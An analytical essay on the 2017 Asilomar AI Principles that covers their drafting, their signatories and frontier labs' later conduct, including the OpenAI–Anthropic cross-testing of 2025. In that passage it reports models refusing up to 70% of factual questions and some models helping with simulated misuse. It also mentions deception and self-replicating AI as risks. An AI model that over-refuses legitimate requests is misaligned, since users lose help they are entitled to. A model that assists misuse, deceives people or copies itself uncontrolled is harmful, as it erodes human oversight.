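# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and whether their signatories honored them

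## What was signed at Asilomar in 2017, and by whom

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference ground on the Californian coast. The institute is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It published the principles on 30 January as an open letter that anyone could sign. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the next day, according to Cuthbertson (2017), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*.

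Some signatories already ran AI laboratories when they signed, and others later did. Their organizations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which are frontier developers, meaning companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. The principles are unusual among declarations of good intent because these signatories' conduct over nearly ten years can now be compared with the text they endorsed. How much that comparison can prove depends on exactly what they endorsed and in what capacity.

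### The conference and the drafting

The 2017 meeting was a sequel to the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The institute then issued two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, which gathered tens of thousands of supporters, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, as GeekWire reported, and was one of five sponsors of the 2017 conference. Asilomar was already associated with self-regulation by scientists because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on limits for recombinant DNA research.

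The Future of Life Institute holds its AI conferences by invitation only, and more than a hundred people came to this one. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the schedule and the attendees. The first full day dealt mainly with automation and the economy, the second with human-level AI and what might follow it, and the last morning with law, policy and ethics. Several future heads of AI companies were on the program. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, joined a panel on how AI was changing work. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had founded DeepMind with Suleyman, gave talks on human-level AI and on superintelligence. Musk sat with Hassabis on a panel about the likely outcomes of building human-level AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, spoke on a panel about AI and law. A workshop in the days before the conference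 included a panel on whether AI that improves itself would advance quickly, slowly or not at all. These signatories had therefore heard the subjects in the text discussed at length, and could hardly claim that nobody in 2017 had thought about them.

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute's account, describes how it drafted the principles. Staff read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of the views in them about how to manage the technology, and shortened it by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the people who were due to attend, asked for improvements and additions, and produced a heavily revised draft for the meeting.

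At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed that draft. They added several new principles, reworded others, and in several cases proposed competing versions of the same principle. The organizers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. The final list contains the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

The 90% threshold applied to each principle separately, so it establishes wide support for every principle but not how many attendees would have backed the whole list. If a hundred people voted on ten principles and a different ten people rejected each one, every principle would pass even though everyone had rejected one. The real votes were surely less scattered than this. Signing the open letter was a stronger act in this one respect, since it meant endorsing all 23 principles together.

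Some signed with reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted principle 19, on not assuming upper limits to AI capabilities, but told the institute that it bothered him. He thought it hinted at an immediate danger from superhuman AI and so distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the principle on value alignment to cover systems that work closely with people as well as highly autonomous ones. In remarks that appear in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, said agreement was hard to reach because the meeting was a standard-setting exercise in a field with "no cohesive identity".

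### The text

The principles fall into three groups: "Research Issues" (1 to 5), "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18), and "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23). The excerpts below, from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), give the key wording of the nine principles that bear most directly on how AI developers have behaved since 2017.

| Principle | Key wording |
|---|---|
| 2, Research Funding | Investment in AI should come with "funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use" |
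| 4, Research Culture | "A culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers |
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams that build AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" |
| 14, Shared Benefit | AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" |
| 15, Shared Prosperity | The wealth that AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity" |
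| 18, AI Arms Race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" |
| 21, Risks | Risks, above all catastrophic or existential ones, need "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact" |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures" |
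| 23, Common Good | Superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization" |

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The worry is that if each generation shortens the work on the next, people may have little time to notice and correct a fault. Principle 22 also covers self-replication, where a system makes copies of itself. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though the principles don't define it. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human deciding on each attack.

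Principle 2 is broader than its title suggests. Only the first of its sample questions is about making AI systems robust against malfunction and hacking. The others are about how people can keep an income and a purpose as automation spreads, how the law can keep pace with AI, and what values and legal status AI should have. Funding for economists and lawyers would therefore count towards this principle, as would funding for computer scientists.

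The other two research principles are general. AI research should aim at beneficial intelligence (1), and researchers should have a healthy exchange with policy-makers (3).

Most of the remaining principles are about AI systems in use. Systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and verifiably so where that is feasible (6). When one causes harm, people should be able to find out why (7), and an AI system involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit (8). Designers and builders share responsibility for the moral consequences of what they make (9). Highly autonomous systems should have goals and behavior that align with human values (10), and all systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity (11). People should control the data they generate (12), and AI applied to personal data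 must not unreasonably restrict people's liberty (13). Humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI (16). Those who control very advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which a society depends (17).

Among the longer-term principles, Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. Principle 20 states that advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth and deserves care and resources to match.

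Nearly every principle uses the word "should". Only three use "must": 13, on personal data and liberty; 21, on risks; and 22, on recursive self-improvement. The drafters therefore used their firmest wording for catastrophic risk and self-improving AI, both of which most people in 2017 regarded as remote.

### The signatures

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported that over 1,500 people had signed the letter by 31 January, a day after publication. The total was above 3,800 by the end of August 2018, when California's legislature endorsed the principles. It is now 5,720, made up of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The total has barely changed since June 2023, when a California legislator introduced a resolution containing the same two figures, reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI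 Principles 2023* (2023).

The institute's page for the letter also gives a lower count, of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, and a publication date of 11 August 2017. The count is outdated and comes from before August 2018. The letter must have been first published earlier than the page says, because newspapers had covered it in January 2017.

Fewer than a third of the 5,720 signatories work in the field, and most had no part in the drafting. The Future of Life Institute checks the names on its open letters by email, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review them, which gives some assurance that the people named did sign.

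A few signatories matter far more than the total number for judging later conduct. The eight people below signed the principles and held, then or later, senior posts at organizations that build AI.

| Signatory | Post in January 2017 | Latest known post up to December 2026 (year) |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive, DeepMind | Chief executive, Google DeepMind (2026) |
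| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief scientist, DeepMind | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind (2025) |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder and head of applied AI, DeepMind | Chief executive, Microsoft AI (2025) |
| Sam Altman | Co-chair, OpenAI; president, Y Combinator | Chief executive, OpenAI (2026) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and research director, OpenAI | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence (2025) |
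| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX; co-chair, OpenAI | Founder of xAI; chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX (2025) |
| Yann LeCun | Director of AI research, Facebook; professor, New York University | Executive chairman, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (2026) |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research group | Chief scientist, Google (2025) |

(AGI, in Legg's title, stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.)

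Six of the eight are on Conn's list of attendees, and Hassabis is on the conference schedule as a speaker. Dean is on neither, but the Future of Life Institute (2018) named Dean as a signatory, so Dean seems to have endorsed a text that others had negotiated.

These signatories had very different amounts of power over what their employers did. Hassabis has led DeepMind throughout. Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019, and by late 2025 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division and Musk had founded xAI, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. LeCun and Dean led research inside companies that other people ran. LeCun's signature is a poor basis for criticizing Meta (formerly Facebook) over a decision he had no authority to make. The useful category is therefore the signatory-led developer, meaning an AI developer that a signatory was running during the period in question, rather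 than any company with a signatory on staff. OpenAI under Altman and xAI under Musk both qualify.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, Suleyman left Google in 2022, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. Each remained a signatory after leaving, but is responsible for a company's conduct only during the years they helped run it.

Less famous signatories from the conference included Anca Dragan, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, and Tasha McCauley. Dragan told the institute that value alignment was "a big one". By July 2026, Dragan was head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley later sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

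The hardest case is Anthropic, a frontier developer that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was at OpenAI in 2017 and sat on panels at both the workshop and the conference. Jack Clark, another founder, was also there. Conn lists no other Anthropic founder. Attending did not mean signing, and published lists of notable signatories differ on Amodei. The version of the reference article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* that was online in March 2026 omitted his name, but a later list includes it. Neither list settles whether he signed, because such lists are selections from 5,720 names and volunteers can edit them.

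If Amodei signed, Anthropic is led by a signatory, and the principles apply to it as they do to OpenAI. If nobody who runs Anthropic signed, it is the most natural comparison, because it is a rival of similar standing whose leaders heard the same discussions and made no such promise. Until someone establishes which is true, any argument that treats Anthropic as a signatory or as a non-signatory is weaker.

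### What the text left out

No company signed the principles. In 2018, the Future of Life Institute carefully attributed endorsement to "AI research leaders at" Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, not to the companies themselves. A personal signature did not commit the signatory's successor, board or investors, even at a laboratory whose founder had signed.

The text has no deadlines, so a developer could put off its safety research for a decade and still say it intended to honor principle 2. It also has no reporting duties, so no signatory had to publish what their laboratory spent on safety or which precautions it had skipped. Nobody had the job of monitoring conduct, and there are no penalties. The only follow-up the Future of Life Institute offers on the letter's page is an email address for people who think their signature was included by mistake.

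The organizers were open about these limits. In the statement that Cuthbertson quoted in January 2017, a spokesperson for the institute called the principles "by no means comprehensive" and "open to differing interpretations", and hoped that they would supply "aspirational goals". The spokesperson said the list also showed how ordinary practice at the time "could violate principles that most participants agreed are important to uphold". The institute was thus warning, the day after publication, that carrying on as usual might already break them.

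## Turning the principles into tests of conduct

Nobody is responsible for settling what the principles mean, so anyone judging the signatories has to do that first. Otherwise the result depends mostly on how that person interprets words such as "beneficial" or "commensurate", and two people can in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct.

### Five questions and four verdicts

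Five questions turn a principle into a test.

1. Who has to act? Principle 5 applies to "teams developing AI systems" and principle 9 to designers and builders, but most of the others identify nobody. For these the judge has to ask who had the power to carry them out.
2. How firm is the wording? "Should" leaves room for an exception if the signatory gives a good reason for it in public. The "must" of principles 13, 21 and 22 leaves none. Principle 9 uses neither word.
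3. When does the principle apply? Some apply all the time. Principle 7 applies only once an AI system has caused harm, and principle 22 only to systems that people design to improve or copy themselves. Nobody can break a principle before its condition arises.
4. What act would keep or break it? It has to be an act that an outsider could observe. Paying for safety research qualifies, but caring about safety does not.
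5. What evidence is enough? A company's announcement proves that it made a promise, not that it kept it. Court records, regulators' findings, outside tests and admissions that embarrass the person making them are all better.

A general accusation is not enough either. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote on its website that intense competition was already forcing the leading AI developers "to cut corners". Principle 5 covers this conduct, but the accusation identifies no developer or safety measure, so it cannot support a verdict on anyone. For the summer 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded nine companies in six domains. These grades apply to particular companies, but a low grade suggests weak safety practice in general, and the judge still has to find an act that a principle rules out.

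The verdict scale has four findings: kept, partly kept, broken, and cannot be judged. The wording of a principle often allows several reasonable readings. A signatory who meets the strictest one has kept the principle, and one who fails even the most lenient has broken it. A signatory who meets the most lenient reading but not the strictest, or who met the principle in some years but not others, has partly kept it.

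A developer can partly keep principle 2, on research funding. Suppose it spends $10 million a year on research into beneficial use while its total investment grows from $100 million to $10 billion. It meets the lenient reading, which requires only that the funding exist, but fails the strict reading, which requires the funding to grow with the investment, because the research share has fallen from 10% to 0.1%.

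We cannot judge whether signatories honored a principle if its wording describes no act, the situation it covers has not yet arisen, or the evidence is secret. That does not mean they honored it. If a developer is hiding the relevant facts, the report should name that developer alongside the finding.

### Whose conduct counts

Because only individuals signed, a company's conduct counts for or against a signatory only if that person had the authority to decide the matter at the time. A chief executive or controlling owner usually has that authority, and a department head has it for the department's own decisions. Signatories get no credit for safety programs that their companies start after they leave. Personal acts, such as public statements, board votes and signatures on later pledges, count regardless of the signatory's post.

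Yann LeCun is a hard case because he led AI research at Meta while Mark Zuckerberg ran the company. LeCun was responsible for decisions inside his research group. If the group published its methods, he deserves credit under principle 4, on transparency among researchers, and if it had suppressed a safety finding, he would deserve blame. If Meta released a model without adequate testing, or let an army use one, he would be responsible only if the decision was his. If he publicly defended a decision someone else made, only the defense would count against him.

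This rule excludes most of what Meta has done since 2017. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Mittelstadt (2019) complained that codes for individuals direct attention to unethical people and away from unethical organizations and business models. That criticism is fair for a declaration that only individuals signed. It doesn't justify blaming LeCun for Zuckerberg's decisions, but it does mean that findings about the signatories don't extend to the whole industry.

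### Principle 5: corner-cutting, not racing

Despite its title, "Race Avoidance", Principle 5 allows teams to compete as hard as they like, provided that they don't weaken or skip safety measures to do so and that they work together to prevent such shortcuts.

The institute read it the same way in 2017. Its commentary on the principle, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), accepted that companies "can't survive if they don't compete" and located the danger in teams that fail to check their systems properly. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told Conn that a team that cuts corners puts a private good above the public good, because it raises the risk of harm to everyone to improve its own chance of success. This helps explain why the principle requires cooperation as well as care. A team that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to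 a rival that does not, but if both agree to the extra testing, neither loses ground to the other.

The test needs a baseline, because AI developers had few common safety standards in 2017. The fairest baseline is the developer's own published commitments or, if it made none, the usual practice of its rivals. Motive also matters, because corner-cutting means dropping a safety measure to release or advance a system sooner. A developer that replaces a useless safety test with a better one is not cutting corners. Dates and internal messages are usually the best evidence of motive.

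Under a strict reading of principle 5, a developer must both cooperate on safety and avoid cutting corners, while under a lenient reading either is enough.

| | Cut no corners | Cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with rivals on safety | Kept | Partly kept |
| Did not cooperate | Partly kept | Broken |

The one exception is a developer that abandons a safety measure it had agreed on with its rivals. It has broken the principle even if it still attends their meetings, because the measure was what they were cooperating on.

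A careless reader can easily judge the Race Avoidance principle broken from its title alone, but its text is about cutting corners on safety standards. In *Remember the Asilomar Principles?*, Gin and Detlaf (2024) asked whether people were following the principles and answered "No. Not really." They pointed out that nobody had paused AI development and that Musk was training a huge model on 100,000 Nvidia chips. But the call for a pause comes from the institute's open letter of March 2023, and training a huge model is racing, which doesn't by itself show that a developer cut corners on safety. They also criticized OpenAI for rating its o1 model a "moderate" risk for bioweapons, although a careful developer tests its models and publishes unwelcome results. Their complaint that Musk was proud of his uncensored chatbot, Grok, is more relevant, but to show that he broke the principle, they would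 need to identify a particular safety measure that his company had skipped.

Readers can just as easily acquit a signatory wrongly. Membership in the Partnership on AI, a forum that large technology companies founded in 2016, does not prove that a company kept principle 5. Conn saw the forum as a hopeful sign, but joining takes little effort, and a membership list does not show that the members agreed on a single safety measure. Conn also quoted Musk's remark that competitors "will crush you" if you stay out of the race. That is a reason to race, which the principle allows, but not an excuse for skipping a safety test.

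### Principle 18: weapons, not competition in general

The title of principle 18, "AI Arms Race", is also broader than its text, which covers only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. A footnote in the institute's commentary, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), confirms this and places racing between companies under principle 5.

Many readers have relied on the principle's title rather than its text. Cuthbertson reported that signatories were supporting principles to protect mankind from "a potential AI arms race". The *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit whose staff included signatories, contains the loose summary "cautions regarding arms races". The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab associates the principles with preventing "detrimental competition such as an AI arms race", and a machine-written summary on AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, contains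 the same mistake. GeekWire correctly described a need to avoid an arms race "in AI-enabled weapons" in January 2017.

Judging by the arms race principle's title alone would put every signatory-led developer in breach, since people often call the competition between OpenAI, Google and xAI an arms race. A less obvious mistake is to treat any military work as a breach. Gin and Detlaf listed OpenAI's decision to allow cooperation with the military as a sign that developers had forgotten the principles. But armies also use AI for translation, supplies and maintenance. Even a system that helps to pick targets is not a lethal autonomous weapon if a human decides on each attack.

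The opposite error is to treat every signatory as innocent on the grounds that nobody can break principle 18 alone. The principle's wording is indeed flawed. The computer scientist Dan Weld told Conn that it didn't "seem to have any operational form". A race needs at least two sides, and each can blame the other while it improves its own weapons. Toby Walsh, who led the institute's 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, told Conn that the world's militaries were already racing. Because that race began before anyone signed, its existence doesn't show whether the signatories honored the principle.

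It is therefore better to judge each signatory by what they contributed. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* warns that "the unilateral actions of a single group could too easily spark an arms race", which implies that a single group can be at fault for one. On the lenient reading, signatories only have to keep the companies they run out of such weapons. On the strict reading, they also have to help prevent the race, for example by supporting legal limits. Signatories who do both have kept the principle, and those who only keep their companies out have partly kept it. A signatory has broken it if a company under their authority knowingly builds or supplies AI for these weapons. Since military contracts are often secret, some cases will be impossible to judge.

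### Which principles can be tested

The table applies the questions to all 23 principles. Where the text identifies nobody, the second column gives the people best placed to act.

| Principle | Who has to act | When it applies | What an outsider can check | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Research Funding | Investors, developers | When someone invests in AI | Spending on research into beneficial use | Yes |
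| 5 Race Avoidance | Teams that develop AI | Always | Joint safety work; skipped safety measures | Yes |
| 8 Judicial Transparency | Developers, courts | When an autonomous system has a role in a court's decision | Whether an authority can audit the explanation | Yes |
| 12 Personal Privacy | Holders of data | When people generate data | Whether people can see, manage and control it | Yes |
| 4 Research Culture | Researchers, developers | Always | Publications and disclosures, but not trust | In part |
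| 6 Safety | Developers, operators | While a system operates | Failures and breaches, but not what was "feasible" | In part |
| 7 Failure Transparency | Developers, operators | After AI causes harm | Investigations of known harms, but not hidden ones | In part |
| 10 Value Alignment | Designers | When a system is highly autonomous | Misbehavior, but not fit with "human values" | In part |
| 13 Liberty and Privacy | Users of personal data | When AI processes personal data | Surveillance, but not what is "unreasonable" | In part |
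| 14 Shared Benefit | Developers, governments | Always | Prices and access, but not "as many people as possible" | In part |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | Owners, governments | When AI creates wealth | Who receives the profits, but not how broad is enough | In part |
| 16 Human Control | People who delegate decisions | When AI could take a decision | Who can approve or overrule, but not how freely people chose | In part |
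| 18 AI Arms Race | Governments, suppliers | Always | Weapons work, but not who started a race | In part |
| 21 Risks | Developers, governments | When a system poses risks | Plans and safeguards, but not whether they are "commensurate" | In part |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | Developers | When a system could rapidly improve or copy itself | Published controls, but not whether they are "strict" | In part |
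| 23 Common Good | Developers, governments | When someone develops superintelligence | Ownership and control, but not "widely shared ethical ideals" | In part |
| 1 Research Goal | Researchers | Always | Only what researchers say they intend | No |
| 3 Science-Policy Link | Researchers, policy-makers | Always | Meetings, but not whether they are "healthy" | No |
| 9 Responsibility | Designers, builders | When AI is advanced | Nothing, because it requires no act | No |
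| 11 Human Values | Designers, operators | Always | Too little, because people disagree about the ideals | No |
| 17 Non-subversion | Those who control very advanced AI | When AI gives them power | Too little, because people disagree about what a healthy society is | No |
| 19 Capability Caution | Everyone | Always | Only beliefs | No |
| 20 Importance | Everyone | As AI advances | Too little, because it is a forecast with a general call for care | No |

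Only four principles are fully testable. Each concerns something that an outsider could go and look for, such as money or an explanation.

The twelve partly testable principles combine a visible act with a word that nobody can measure. Under Principle 21, for example, an outsider can see whether a developer has a plan for catastrophic risks, but can't tell whether the plan is commensurate with their expected impact without knowing how probable the catastrophe is. An accident that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths at a probability of 1%, and 100 at 0.01%. AI researchers' probability estimates for the largest risks differ by more than that factor of 100. But a developer that trains powerful models with no plan at all has broken the principle at either probability.

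The remaining seven principles concern intentions, beliefs or contested ideals. They may still be worth stating, but they provide no basis for crediting or blaming any signatory.

### The critics, and the 90% defense

Criticism of the wording began within two days of publication. Bill Hibbard, who had attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not among the guests at Asilomar, objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that principles 7 and 8 were "much too narrow", since they provide for transparency only after harm and in court. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system. He argued that such systems will affect people in ways too complex and subtle for them to perceive. Principle 7 would not help people harmed in this way, because they could not invoke it without noticing the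 harm.

Hibbard considered the objection that disclosure would help criminals build dangerous AI. He answered that respectable companies hide misconduct too, as Volkswagen had done in its emissions software. He thought criminals would give themselves away by the computing power, electricity and data they used. He refused to sign because signing would have meant accepting the omission of disclosure from the principles. That omission also makes the other principles harder to test, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own conduct.

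In *Principles for AI* (2019), the Australian consultant Roger Clarke merged 30 sets of principles into a list of 50 and counted how many of the 50 each set reflected. The Asilomar principles scored 11, close to the average of 10, so by this measure they were ordinary for their time. Google's principles scored 7, Microsoft's scored 5, and the European Commission's guidelines of April 2019 scored 37. The average was low even though Clarke gave credit for any trace of an idea, however weak the wording.

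The score measures coverage, though, not how firm or testable a text is. None of Clarke's ten themes is about competition between developers or about weapons, so principles 5 and 18 probably added little to the score. His comments on individual principles are more useful. He objected that principle 3 leaves out the people whom AI affects, that principle 10 covers only "highly autonomous" systems, and that principle 22 requires strict controls on only a small class of systems. These limits are real, but a narrow principle is often easier to apply, and principle 22 would be much harder to test if it covered all AI.

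*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) attributes the principles' faults to who was invited. Prominent critics of the AI industry, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, neither attended the conference nor signed the principles, while people with a financial interest in AI helped to run it. Publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, and its organizer, Paul Berg, later warned that it would be too late for this kind of self-regulation once company scientists dominated a field. The text of the principles supports the paper's criticism in one respect, since none of the 23 mentions bias or discrimination, subjects on which several of the absent critics work. But the paper puts attendance at over 1,000, roughly ten times too high. It also argues that the principles promote longtermism, a movement concerned with the distant future, which describes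 the last five principles far better than the other 18.

The privacy of the meeting also makes the principles harder to interpret. Lawyers who disagree about a statute can look up the debate that produced it. Asilomar had an informal confidentiality agreement, and Conn posted only the talks that speakers had approved, so outsiders have no full record of what the drafters meant by "commensurate" or "broadly".

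Nearly all these critics complain that the principles are vague. Hibbard asked how anyone should balance the values of people who disagree, and noted that principles 14 and 15 could be compatible with subsistence payments for those who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI. Blue and Hogan pointed out that something undirected can still be beneficial, which undermines the contrast principle 1 draws between the two. Mittelstadt attributes the vagueness to words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people hold different and reasonable views of what they require, and the disagreement emerges only when someone tries to apply them. For example, a company that offers a free chatbot and a union that wants a share of the company's profits could both endorse principle 15.

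In the drafters' defense, they could not have reached 90% agreement without vague wording. If principle 2 had required laboratories to spend a tenth of their budgets on safety, both the attendees who thought this too little and those who thought it too much would probably have rejected it. Mittelstadt, though a critic, also observed that the more varied people are, the more abstract the values on which they can agree. One signatory told the Future of Life Institute that its list was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, and a list made that way tends to keep only what the proposals had in common.

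This defense explains the vague wording but does not fully excuse it. Principle 18 reached 90% agreement with the fairly precise phrase "lethal autonomous weapons", and principle 8 did so while requiring an explanation that a competent authority can audit, so precision was evidently possible on some subjects. The defense also makes the 90% less impressive, because people who agree on a word may not agree on what to do. It would be unfair to judge signatories by a demanding interpretation they never accepted, but they all accepted at least the lenient one, so failing to meet it is enough to judge a principle broken.

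Mittelstadt doubted that better wording would have been enough. He compared AI development with medicine, where ethical principles do influence practice, and found that AI lacked four things that medicine has. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient first, whereas a company's staff owe their main duty to its shareholders. Second, medicine has long-standing norms, which the profession has revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Third, it has ethics committees and other proven ways of turning principles into everyday rules. Fourth, doctors who break those rules can lose their license, while AI developers don't need one. Signing a code without enforceable duties therefore "costs developers nothing", in Mittelstadt's words, and can improve their reputation at once.

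The comparison is a little harsh on a two-year-old text because medical ethics took centuries to develop, but enforcement doesn't need that long. The organizers came to much the same view. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* welcomes ethical principles as a first step but describes them as "insufficient in their robustness and capacity" to govern AI, and calls for a move beyond soft law (rules without legal force).

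## Cooperation on safety between rival developers

Most complaints about principle 5 concern corner-cutting, but the principle also asks teams to "actively cooperate" to prevent it. AI leaders have recommended cooperation far more often than they have practiced it. The weakest evidence of cooperation is a call for it, a public statement that developers should work together, which anyone can make alone. An agreement, in which rivals make a promise to one another, is stronger. The strongest evidence is a joint act, something two or more rivals have done together for which they gave up some money, time, secrecy or reputation. The word "actively" suggests joint acts, though on a lenient reading an agreement is enough.

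A company that delays its own model out of caution makes a sacrifice, and may hope that others will follow, but it has not cooperated with anyone. Principle 5 allows racing, but whether developers slowed down still matters because most of the calls in 2026 were for a slower pace. It also matters because leaders who ignore their own advice give rivals little reason to trust their other promises.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

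The earliest joint work came in June 2017, within five months of the signing, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including the signatory Shane Legg, published a method for training AI systems from human judgments of their behavior. They presented it as safety research, and developers later used versions of it to train chatbots. The project took only a few researchers' time, but the two laboratories were direct rivals.

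OpenAI then made a much larger promise in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman and Sutskever were both on OpenAI's board at the time.

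OpenAI has never used the clause. It came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when the board that had just removed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger. But the board was trying to solve a leadership crisis, and Anthropic declined.

Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI honored this clause of its Charter, because they can't tell whether the condition for using it has arisen. The Charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to success, and a company is badly placed to judge when it should give up competing. By late 2026 Anthropic was at least a plausible candidate for such a rival, since it presents itself as the cautious developer and its chief executive believes that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

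OpenAI's later statement, *Our principles*, describes cooperation more loosely. The company expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Collaborating for a period is a much smaller commitment than ceasing to compete. The company also promises to be open about when and why its principles change.

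### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which is close to what principle 5 requires.

Musk signed the letter. Two weeks earlier, on 9 March, he had incorporated xAI in Nevada. He announced the company publicly in July, and it released its first model, Grok-1, in November. This looks hypocritical, and some of the criticism is fair, because Musk asked the leading laboratories to pause while he was preparing to compete with them. But xAI probably didn't breach the letter's terms, since Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own published test scores, and the six months had ended in September. It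 does count against Musk that xAI did nothing visible during those months towards the shared protocols, which were the cooperative part of the proposal.

None of the leading laboratories announced a pause in response. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing schedule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. It compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This objection to the pause is reasonable, but it has less force against the shared protocols, which laboratories could have drafted without stronger models to study.

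### The Frontier Model Forum and the 2025 safety tests

Four months after the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members and several philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

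The Frontier Model Forum is better evidence of cooperation than membership of the Partnership on AI, because its members made a specific promise to share information with one another. But that information is confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether it has led any company to change a model or delay a release. The forum's fund was also small for companies of this size, and xAI was not among the forum's founders.

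In a clearer case of cooperation, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's testers so that they could see how the underlying models behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's models on most of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate down but made them less useful.

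Each company took a real risk by letting its main competitor look for faults in its products and publish them. This is the kind of cooperation principle 5 describes, since a developer that expects a rival to test its models has more reason not to skip its own tests. The main limitation is that the companies had already released all the models, so neither had to hold one back because of what the other found. Relations were also poor enough that Anthropic soon cut off another OpenAI team's access to its models for breaking its terms of use, though OpenAI described the two matters as unrelated.

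### The calls of 2026

The calls for a slower pace began among staff. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace.

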